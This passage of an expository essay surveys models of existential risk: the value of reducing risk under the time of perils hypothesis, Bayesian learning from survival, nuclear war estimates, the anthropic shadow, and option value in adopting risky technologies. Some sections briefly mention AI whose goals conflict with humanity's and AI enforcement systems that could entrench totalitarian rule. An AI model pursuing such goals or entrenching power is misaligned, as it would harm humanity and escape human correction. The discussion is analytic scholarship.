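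The size of these benefits depends largely on the assumptions. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would lower that figure to 40%, or to 15% if the company also moved the computing power from its paused research into safety. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

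A developer might not pause even when it should, because other people would suffer much of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator who deals with this by capping how much a technology can expand in each period. In one extension of their model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example because people develop vaccines or new laws, but this is less likely if the technology has already spread widely. Slower expansion therefore gives people more time to fix the danger while it is still easy to fix. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no such effect, because safety in it depends on how advanced and rich a society is, so waiting alone does not improve it.

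## Is a lasting fall in risk credible?

In the growth models, risk falls because people become rich enough to pay for safety. Some writers expect a fall for broader reasons. Their view, called the time of perils hypothesis, is that existential risk is unusually high now but will be very low later, if humanity survives that long. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many worlds on which a species discovers science and suddenly gains the power to destroy itself. Some of these civilisations limit what they do and survive, while others perish.

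Parfit called our time the hinge of history and thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but hopes that humanity will reach existential security.

### What safety is worth if the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. Nothing has any value after a catastrophe, and there is no time preference. If humanity survives the present century, then this century and all later ones are together worth

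v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

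This is awkward for people who think both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most don't help. If people remove one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, the gain is worth 5% of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%. If they cut the risk by 10% in every century forever, starting from 20%, the gain is still five-ninths of a century.

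Growth in value helps more, but mainly when the risk is already low. If the nth century from now is worth n² times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as this century if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and about five million times as much if it is a constant 0.02%.

### How a later fall changes the answer

Now suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, q. The gain from the same cut becomes

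fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. If r is 20%, N is 10 and q is 0.01%, the second term is 0.2 × 0.134 × 9,999 × fv, or about 268fv. The first term adds 0.9fv, so the cut is worth about 269fv instead of fv.

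The table gives this multiple of fv for other cases, all with a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

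Risk has to fall soon, as well as to a very low level. If it stayed at 20% per century for 50 centuries, humanity would have only a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving to benefit from the fall.

A high present risk can be a reason to do more if risk will later fall. If the danger lasts ten centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 91fv when the present risk is 1% a century and 388fv when it is 10%. Above 10%, its value falls because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive the other nine dangerous centuries.

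The expected fall also changes how much risk people should accept today. Suppose a project brings a gain equal to 1% of a century's value, v, and people enjoy that gain whatever happens later. If the risk stays at 20% for ever, surviving this century is worth 5v, and the break-even risk for the project is 0.2%. If safety comes after ten centuries, surviving is worth about 1,350v, and the break-even risk is about 1 in 135,000. So a generation that expects its successors to be reckless has less reason to be careful, which could help make the expectation come true.

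### What could bring the risk down

Thorstad's main doubt is whether the risk will fall at all. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Later technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will reverse the trend. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis of a lasting fall "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper. By 2023 he claimed only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which is the most his objections can show.

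EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Shulman's list of seven developments that he thinks could bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries. One is wealth, which the models of growth have already covered. Others are defences against particular dangers, such as cheap detection of pathogens, or local production that could recover quickly after a disaster.

Defences can create new dangers. Learning to deflect asteroids would reduce a natural risk, but people could also use the technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Thorstad reports that Ord opposes developing it for this reason.

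Risk might also fall permanently because there are only a limited number of dangerous inventions to make. How reassuring this is depends on the number, which nobody knows. If each invention carries a 2% risk, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten of them but only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred. Running out of inventions would also end only the transition risk. People would still know how to engineer a pathogen, for example, so running out might stop the risk from rising but would not by itself make it very low.

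Sagan and Ord put more hope in wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who still has to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* responds on both, starting with unity. A world government would act for only 20 times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, and for less than seven times as many as China's or India's. Even if the risk fell by a factor of 20, from 20% to 1% a century, it would only reach the first column of the table. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments more patient, but voters may well reject a government far more patient than they are.

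The argument about unity seems hasty, because a single government could reduce risk by much more than twentyfold. Rival governments may be unable to end an arms race however much they care about its victims, but a single government would have no rival to race against. The harder problem is making an institution last. A safe future of 10,000 centuries is far longer than any government has survived, and every collapse or change of regime could bring back the old dangers.

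Settling space would protect humanity from a disaster confined to one planet, but removing all natural risk would hardly change Ord's estimate of total existential risk over the next century. He puts the total at one in six and the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000. He thinks most of the danger comes from engineered pathogens and from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either, since a group able to kill everyone on Earth could probably send its pathogen to Mars too.

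Distance would give better protection. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare for an approaching threat. But settling many such stars would take millennia. If it took 5,000 years and the risk was 20% a century until then, the prospect of safety would add almost nothing to the value of reducing risk today, as the table shows. Some writers also expect settlement to increase the risk by causing wars.

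The remaining items on Shulman's list depend on advanced AI. AI that reliably does what people intend could block dangerous AI systems and many other threats. AI police could also enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If that is possible, it would solve the problem of institutional decay, which none of the other causes does.

However, the transition risk is large, because building such a system could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A system that could enforce a good treaty for billions of years could also keep a totalitarian regime in power for as long, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad leaves AI out because he thinks the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. His doubts therefore don't cover what may be both the most promising and the most dangerous cause of a lasting fall in risk.

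### Several dangerous periods

Even if the present danger passes, others like it may follow. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán compares scenarios with one dangerous period and with two. He calls each period a great filter and suggests that AI might be the first, and that later ones might include hostile aliens or the death of the sun. In one example, two dangerous centuries are 500 years apart.

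The next table gives his results in days of present-day human welfare. In each case, people cut the annual risk by 0.01% of its level, and each future year is worth as much as this one. The risk between and after the dangerous periods is 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century.

| Path of the risk | Cut lasts 5 years | Cut lasts 50 years | Cut lasts 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18 days | 1.7 days | 16 days |
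| One dangerous period | 3.2 days | 32 days | 114 days |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 26 days | 139 days |
| Exponential fall | 0.19 days | 1.8 days | 18 days |

A second dangerous period lowers the value of a short-lived cut in risk by about 18% (Muñoz Morán writes 25%, but his own results give the lower figure). The loss is small because humanity would probably survive the second period, with most of its future still ahead. A cut that lasts 2,000 years is more valuable with two dangerous periods than with one, because it protects people in both. But Muñoz Morán doubts that any measure's effects would last more than about 50 years.

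With the numbers he chose, an exponential fall in risk makes safety today barely more valuable than it would be under constant risk. A decline adds little to that value unless it reduces risk substantially before a catastrophe is likely.

The outlook is much worse if dangerous periods never stop recurring. Suppose this century and every tenth century after it carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and all the others carry none. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and on average it comes in the fifth dangerous century, about 4,000 years from now.

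The low risk that remains after the dangerous period is also less safe than it looks. A reader of the shorter version, Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, objected that a risk of 0.01% a year leaves only a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years, even for a civilisation that has already lasted two million. Muñoz Morán replied that people could put a much lower figure into his model, but that the risk might also rise over time.

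The same objection applies to Thorstad's model. At a risk of 0.01% a century, humanity lasts a million years on average, and its chance of lasting a billion is practically zero. Humanity would have a real chance of surviving for ever only if the risk kept falling after the time of perils, fast enough that the risks of each century added up to a finite sum.

### Survival for a billion years

Thorstad also objects to how people describe small changes in risk. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a population of one billion living on Earth for a billion years, which amounts to 10^16 future lives of 100 years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 100 million lives.

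The 10^−8 here is a change in the probability of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls that probability cumulative risk, so he uses the term differently from the economists, for whom it is the sum X. He argues that even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk of about 1.6 × 10^−6 per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the equation is

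(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

This gives an r of about 1.8 × 10^−6, slightly higher than his figure, but it still supports his point that a risk of 20% a century would have to fall by a factor of more than 100,000. He thinks calling that a small reduction is misleading, and he doubts that people today can control the risk in distant centuries at all.

His concern about control can greatly change cost estimates. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that reduces biological risk by 1%. In their most favourable case, which assumes that a population of ten billion would otherwise survive for a million years, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. If total existential risk is 20% a century, Thorstad's formula raises the cost to $50. If, in addition, the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250.

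Thorstad's argument about the size of the reduction, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is weaker because it assumes the same risk in every century. A reader of the blog version gave a counterexample. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% adds 10^−8 to the overall chance of lasting a billion years, without changing the risk in any century after the first thousand years.

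Humanity can also have a fair chance of lasting a billion years without the risk being low on every path that people consider possible. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and gives the remaining 1% to a path on which it soon falls and humanity has a 50% chance of lasting a billion years. Her overall probability that humanity lasts that long is then 0.5%, or 500,000 times Thorstad's 10^−8. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to surviving a billion years.

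The value of safety today can therefore come mostly from a path that people consider unlikely. Another reader of the blog post proposed a model with ten dangerous centuries followed by low risk, and gave it a weight of one in twenty. If the alternative is a constant risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk is worth about 14fv when the later risk is 0.01% a century, and about 1,300fv when it is one in a million, a guess that readers attribute to Shulman.

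In the same discussion, Thorstad answered that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it. It is fair to ask for an argument, because at a credence of one in a billion, even the path with a later risk of one in a million would add almost nothing. The proposed causes of a fall, AI above all, seem to justify a much higher credence, but we can't tell from them whether it should be 5% or 0.1%.

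## Learning the size of the risk from having survived

People who don't know how high the risk is can learn something about it from having survived. A long period without a catastrophe is more likely if the risk is low, so survivors have reason to lower their estimate, even if the risk itself hasn't changed.

### Updating an unknown constant hazard

Suppose the hazard rate δ is constant but unknown, and people start with some credence in each possible value (their prior). After surviving t years, they should use Bayes' theorem to multiply each credence by the probability of surviving that long at that hazard rate, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. This probability is e^(−δt), so the highest values of δ lose credence fastest.

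The calculation is easiest if the prior is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to

δ^(a−1) e^(−bδ)

where a and b are positive constants. The expected hazard is then a/b. Multiplying the density by e^(−δt) gives

δ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)δ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so the expected hazard after surviving t years is

a/(b + t)

If a is 1 and b is 1,000 years, people start with an estimate of 0.1% a year. They lower it to 0.05% after 1,000 years and to 0.01% after 9,000.

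This is a slow way to learn. With the same prior, people would have to survive for about a million years before their estimate fell to one in a million a year, and about 100 million years before it fell to Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million. A few safe decades are therefore not enough to show that a new technology meets such a limit.

Seen from the start, the chance of surviving t years is the average of e^(−δt) over the prior, which is

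(b/(b + t))^a

In the example, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 50%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 9%. If the hazard were known to be 0.1% a year, the chances would be 37% and 0.0045%. Uncertainty makes very long survival more likely because the hazard might be much lower than average. But the chance of survival still goes to zero eventually. The finite-sum theorem also applies to estimated risks, and the expected hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for its sum to be finite.

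### When an unknown hazard leaves a chance of lasting survival

As t grows, e^(−δt) goes to zero for every positive δ and stays at 1 only if δ is zero. If the hazard δ is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving for ever therefore equals the prior probability that δ is exactly zero, which is zero under a gamma prior.

Suppose people assign 10% credence to a hazard of exactly zero and spread the other 90% over the gamma prior above. Their chance of surviving for ever is 10%. If they survive for 9,000 years, their credence in a zero hazard rises to 53%, and so does their chance of surviving for ever. But they had only a 19% chance of getting that far, and 53% of 19% is 10%, so the original figure already accounts for the increase.

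A hazard of exactly zero is hard to believe in, given asteroids and supervolcanoes. It is easier to believe that the hazard might fall over time. For any mixture of possible paths,

S_∞ = the average of e^(−X)

where X is each path's cumulative risk. This is positive if, and only if, people have some credence in a path on which X is finite. With 20% credence in a path where X is 0.1, and 80% in a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for ever is 0.2 × e^(−0.1), or about 18%. Averaging X first would give the wrong answer, because the average is infinite and e^(−X) would then be zero.

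People can't always tell a safe path from a doomed one just by having survived. A constant hazard of 0.01% a year adds up to an X of 0.1 over 1,000 years. If the safe path also has a total X of 0.1, all of it within those 1,000 years, both paths give a 90.5% chance of surviving the period. Survivors should then raise their credence in both by the same factor, although only the safe path leaves any chance of lasting for ever. To tell the paths apart, they need evidence about what causes the risk and whether those causes will persist.

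### A lower estimate without added safety

Now suppose people think the hazard is either 1% or 0.01% a year, with equal credence in each.

| Years survived | Credence in the 1% hazard | Expected hazard per year | Chance, from today, of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% | – |
| 100 | 27% | 0.28% | 68% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.017% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 45% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 18% |

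The expected hazard falls by a factor of 50 in 1,000 years, although neither possible hazard changes. If 1,000 civilisations start out, half with each hazard, about three of the dangerous ones and 476 of the safe ones are left after 500 years. The average hazard among the survivors is then 0.017% a year, but only because most of the dangerous civilisations are gone. The three that remain still face 1% a year, about 60 times the hazard they have reason to expect.

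Halving the actual hazard, whatever its size, would raise people's chance of surviving the next century from 68% to 80%. Waiting a century and then revising the estimate would leave that chance at 68%. Learning can help people survive only if it changes what they do, which raises the question of when to act on new information.

A rule that estimated risk must fall over time is therefore a weak safeguard, because people could comply with it for centuries by doing nothing and surviving. A useful rule would require people to estimate how much of the fall came from changes in the world, such as fewer weapons or better defences.

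### Sixty-six years without a nuclear war

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and compares the 66 years that followed to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, where heads would have meant nuclear war.

Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior, which treats every annual probability of war from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 66 years without war, her credence in a probability p is proportional to (1 − p)^66. Her estimate for the next year is then 1 in 68, or about 1.5%, and the chance of n more years without war is

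67/(67 + n)

That gives her a 50% chance of getting through another 67 years and about a 6% chance of getting through another 1,000. If she knew that the risk was 1 in 68 every year, her chance of getting through 1,000 years would be less than one in two million. By 2026 the record had grown to 71 years, which lowers her estimate of the annual risk to 1 in 73.

The formula is almost the same as the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of the rule, applies it to the journal *Nature*, which was then 123 years old. The rule gives *Nature* a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 10% chance of lasting another 1,107. If the journal were known to have a 1 in 60 chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting another 123 years would be only 13%, because its long record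 would add no information about the risk. The critique argues for a position between these two, because people usually know something about the time scales involved and should include that in the prior.

The same criticism applies to the uniform prior for nuclear war, which begins with an average risk of 50% a year. Someone whose prior had an average of 1% might reasonably end up at 0.6% after the 66 years, and someone who began at 0.1% would still be at about 0.09%. (These figures use beta distributions, the usual family of priors for an unknown probability, with parameters 1 and 99, and 1 and 999.)

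The record is good evidence only against high risks. Hellman calculates that an annual risk of 10% would leave about one chance in 1,000 of 66 years without nuclear war, and a risk of 3% would leave 13%. At 1% the chance is 52%, and at 0.1% it is 94%. These last two chances differ by less than a factor of two, so the record barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Yet at 1% a year, a nuclear war during the lifetime of a child born today is more likely than not, while at 0.1% the chance is about 8%.

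### What near misses add

How close each year came to war also gives information about the risk. Hellman describes 1962 as a year in which the coin teetered on its edge before it fell. He draws a comparison with Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. But its tyres failed at least 30 times as often as those of an ordinary long-haul aircraft, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Engineers could have seen beforehand that Concordes had often got halfway through this sequence.

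For nuclear war, the simplest version of the method is

annual risk = crises per year × chance that a crisis ends in war

If there was one major crisis in 66 years, and it had a one in three chance of leading to war, which was President Kennedy's lower estimate for 1962, the risk is about 0.5% a year. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which gives 0.015% a year. Using near misses therefore makes the estimate depend less on an arbitrary prior, but it still depends on a judgement about how likely a crisis is to escalate.

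Hellman's own estimate is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years. At the past rate, that period would include 15 major crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. His argument is very strong at the low end of Kennedy's odds, which gives about a 0.2% chance of getting through all 15 without nuclear war, but it fails on Bundy's odds, which give an 86% chance.

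Later discoveries support a higher figure than Bundy's. American decision-makers in 1962 did not know that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, or that the submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. The torpedoes came to light only 40 years later. A crew member reported that one captain had ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him down, and Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would have been used. So estimates can also rise without any change in the actual risk, even decades after the danger has passed.

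Surviving a near miss is evidence in both directions, since it shows that crises happen and also that they need not end in war. Suppose there have been k crises in 66 years and people start with a uniform prior for the chance of escalation. They should then put that chance at 1/(k + 2), which makes the annual risk

k/66 × 1/(k + 2)

The estimated risk is 0.5% a year after one survived crisis and 1.3% after ten, but it never exceeds 1.5%, however many crises there have been. A long list of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence of high risk than it seems, if people know nothing else about how close each one came to disaster.

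Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, identifies two crises, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. He starts counting from the first, which leaves one crisis in the following 57 years, and he gives each crisis an average chance of about 44% of causing nuclear war. He reports an 11% chance of war within 40 years, but his own inputs give about 27%. Starting in 1955 would give two crises in 64 years and raise the 27% to 43%. With so few crises, choices such as the start date can affect the estimate more than the data do.

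### Discount rates that fall with the horizon

A planner with no pure time preference weights each future date by the chance that anyone will be alive then. If the hazard is constant but unknown, that weight is the average of e^(−δt) over the possible hazards δ. The discount rate is the rate at which the weight falls, and it equals the expected hazard for people who have survived to that date. In the example with possible hazards of 1% and 0.01%, the discount rate is about 0.5% a year at first, 0.28% a century from now and 0.01% after 1,000 years.

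The biologist Peter Sozou used this idea to explain impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that a known, constant hazard should produce exponential discounting, but that people in experiments behave as if the hazard fell with the length of the delay. An unknown hazard can account for this. With a gamma prior in which a is 1, the weight on a reward after a delay of t is

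1/(1 + t/b)

which is hyperbolic discounting. Someone who updates properly won't reverse her plans, however. If b is 1,000, year 200 has 92% of the weight of year 100 when she compares them today, and it still has 92% if she survives to year 100 and compares them then. Reversals occur only if she forgets what she has learned and goes back to her original prior.

The same mathematics applies when economists disagree about discount rates. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001) surveyed 2,160 economists and found that even if each believes in a constant rate, the wide spread of their opinions makes the effective rate fall substantially over time. For example, if half favour 1% a year and half favour 7%, the average weight on year 200 is 6.8%, whereas at the average rate of 4% it would be 0.03%. Almost all of the 6.8% comes from the half who favour 1%, a point Weitzman made in the title of a 1998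 article, *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*.

Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates for public projects, according to Maureen Cropper and colleagues (2014), but the theory behind them is disputed. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, shows that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted expected utility generally supports Weitzman's rule for uncertain interest rates. This objection does not apply to an unknown extinction hazard δ, because the average of e^(−δt) is then the probability of surviving to time t, which a planner who maximises expected welfare has to use.

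The philosopher Christian Tarsney has used uncertainty about hazard rates to assess longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions now. One worry is that later events may undo whatever we achieve. Suppose we are 99% confident that such events have a hazard rate of 1% a year, and 1% confident that the rate is one in a million a year. A benefit that lasts until such an event happens then has an expected duration of about 10,100 years, compared with 101 years if we calculated it from the average rate.

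But 99% of that expected duration comes from a possibility they consider very unlikely. If their credence in it were one in 10,000, the expected duration would drop to 200 years. A calculation like this can show that the far future might matter a great deal, but it is only as reliable as the evidence for that small credence. A few decades of survival provide almost no evidence about a rate of one in a million.

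### The anthropic shadow

All these updates treat survival as ordinary evidence. One objection is that people could never have observed anything else, because no one would be left after an extinction to observe it.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the problem with a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that one occurs in some past interval and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that we are here, the probability that an eruption occurred is

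PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 1 in 11, or 5.5 times lower than P. That ratio increases as eruptions become deadlier, and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The title refers to the part of possible history that nobody could live to see.

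Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The formula starts from a known P and predicts what survivors will find. Survivors have the opposite problem, because they know what they have found and want to estimate P. If there were k eruptions in n periods, in a particular order, and humanity survived them all, the probability of that history is

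(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n−k)

The factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which value makes the history most likely. The rest of the expression is the formula for the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin, which is highest when P equals the observed frequency, k/n.

Suppose there was one eruption in 11 periods. Those who worry about the shadow would say that P, the true chance of an eruption per period, may well be 50%, since survivors in such a world would typically see an eruption in about one period in 11. Given survival, this record is about four times as likely if P is 50% as if it is 1 in 11. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if P is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours the lower figure by about 72 to 1. Thomas thinks the argument for the shadow leaves out the evidence from survival itself.

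Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. She would estimate the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency in the usual way. Thomas thinks an Earthling with the same information should reach the same estimate, because they have the same evidence about eruptions. He considers it irrelevant that the Earthling couldn't have lived to see a different history.

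Survivorship bias is real in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found such people even if the diet had no effect. If he instead picks ten young people who eat the diet and all of them reach 100, that is strong evidence that it helps. Thomas says neither case is exactly like humanity's, so the comparison with survivorship bias doesn't settle the question, and he bases his own argument on the coin tosses and the Martian.

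That argument seems sound for a constant chance of eruption, but it relies on a contested principle.

He assumes that people should match their credence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers instead imagine someone who doesn't yet know which of all the people who ever live she is. When she learns that she is one particular person, she should give more credence to worlds with few people, and so to early extinction. This version of the doomsday argument would raise the estimated risk. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues against any such effect. It holds that the world's present age rules out shorter lifetimes but is not otherwise evidence of an early end.

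The dispute affects the bounds on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that if observers take a long time to evolve, they will always find a long safe period behind them. In the extreme case, where humans needed all of their 200,000 years to become able to study their past, those years would provide no evidence about the risk under the corrected method. Thomas replies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of a low risk. When he includes this evidence, the correction disappears and the original bound still holds.

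Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the date of the Earth's formation instead of its survival. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, observers would most likely live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could stop them from forming. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait for one is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets a minimum of 4.5 billion years.

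## Deciding on risk while still learning

People who learn about a danger only by surviving it lower their estimate of the risk without becoming any safer. If they can learn about the danger before they act, the information can help them avoid it, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to accept less risk today.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as flooding a wild valley for a dam. If people leave the valley alone this year, they can still build next year, when they may know more about what the valley is worth. Once they build, they can't restore the valley, whatever they learn. To justify building now, the dam's expected benefits must therefore exceed its expected costs by at least the value of being able to decide later, which economists call option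 value.

Suppose a new technology would permanently raise the value of the future by 5%. With probability p it is dangerous, and introducing it then carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. Otherwise it is safe. If people must decide now or never, and the future without the technology is worth 1, they should go ahead if

1.05 × (1 − 0.2p) ≥ 1

This holds up to a p of 23.8%. The overall risk is then 4.8%, the ordinary break-even risk for a gain of 5%.

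Now suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and that the late start would leave a gain of 4.5%. People who wait will introduce the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.045(1 − p). Acting at once is better only if

1.05 − 0.21p > 1.045 − 0.045p

which requires a p below 3%, or an overall risk below 0.6%. The chance to wait lowers the break-even risk by a factor of nearly eight, although the technology is no more dangerous than before. If p is 10%, the risk of acting now is 2%, which looks well worth taking. But acting now is worth 1.029 and waiting is worth 1.0405.

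The size of this effect depends on how much people would learn and how much they would lose by waiting. The tests in the next table never fail a safe technology.

| What waiting offers | Gain left after waiting | Highest risk worth taking now |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to wait | – | 4.8% |
| A test that catches every dangerous technology | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| A test that catches half of them | 4.5% | 1.2% |
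| A test that catches a tenth of them | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| A test that catches every dangerous technology | 1% | 4.0% |

The test in the fourth row is so weak that it never justifies the delay. Option value also counts against irreversible precautions. For example, a permanent ban on a technology gives up the chance to use it if research later shows it to be safe.

### When only exposure teaches

Waiting has no option value if people can learn about a risk only by taking it. Taking the risk does not help them decide either if the first sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself. People who survive a trial become more optimistic, so they have no new reason to stop, and after a catastrophe nobody is left to act on the bad news.

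As with an unknown hazard rate, repeated use of a technology is less dangerous overall when its risk is uncertain than when the same average risk is known. If a technology has a known 1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each use, the chance of surviving 100 uses is 37%. If there is instead a 5% chance that every use carries a 20% risk, and a 95% chance that the technology is harmless, the first use is still 1% risky, but the chance of surviving 100 uses is 95%. This holds only for repeated use of the same technology, because the chance of surviving one use each of 100 such technologies with independent dangers is again 37%.

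Exposure to a risk can be more useful if it produces warnings that people survive. Two economic models of technology adoption lead to different recommendations largely because their assumptions about the source of such warnings differ.

### Gradual adoption and Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. With probability μ, a disaster is on its way and will arrive at a rate of λ a year. It would do damage in every sector that uses the technology, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. As long as nothing happens, Bayes' theorem lowers μ at the rate

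dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 10% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to 3.9% after 20 years without a disaster and to 0.9% after 50. The planner therefore lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first and lets others follow as a disaster becomes less likely. Under weak assumptions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

Faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Let α be what a sector produces per unit of the new technology's quality, and L the highest damage, in the same units, at which the sector should still adopt it. For a given μ and quality gap between the technologies, L − α is proportional to ρ − g_N, where g_N is the rate at which the new technology improves. With a ρ of 5%, raising g_N from 3% to 4% halves L − α. L falls because the damage from a disaster would grow along with the technology, and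 because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far ahead. In the early years, faster improvement can instead raise L, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

The disaster in this model reduces output but leaves people alive to respond. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes this last assumption. In his two-period model, harm shows itself only through real use, and wider use makes it more likely to show. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, the harm would cost 5, and the second period has 90% of the weight of the first. Without any learning, people should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If they can withdraw it later, they should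 adopt it fully up to a chance of about 32%, because the first period will tell them whether to continue. (The formula in his January 2024 version has a sign error, which would put this limit at 46%.)

If they cannot withdraw it, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 12%. At a 20% chance, they should adopt it about halfway, so that they learn something without committing completely.

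Gans's argument concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he separates from catastrophic risk. It extends to existential risk only if using the technology produces smaller failures that resemble the fatal one. Otherwise people would learn about the harm only when it happened, and there would be no second period in which to use what they learned.

### Thresholds nobody has located

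Some dangers may depend on how far people take an activity rather than how long they are exposed to it. For example, a catastrophe might follow once the stock of a pollutant passes some unknown level.

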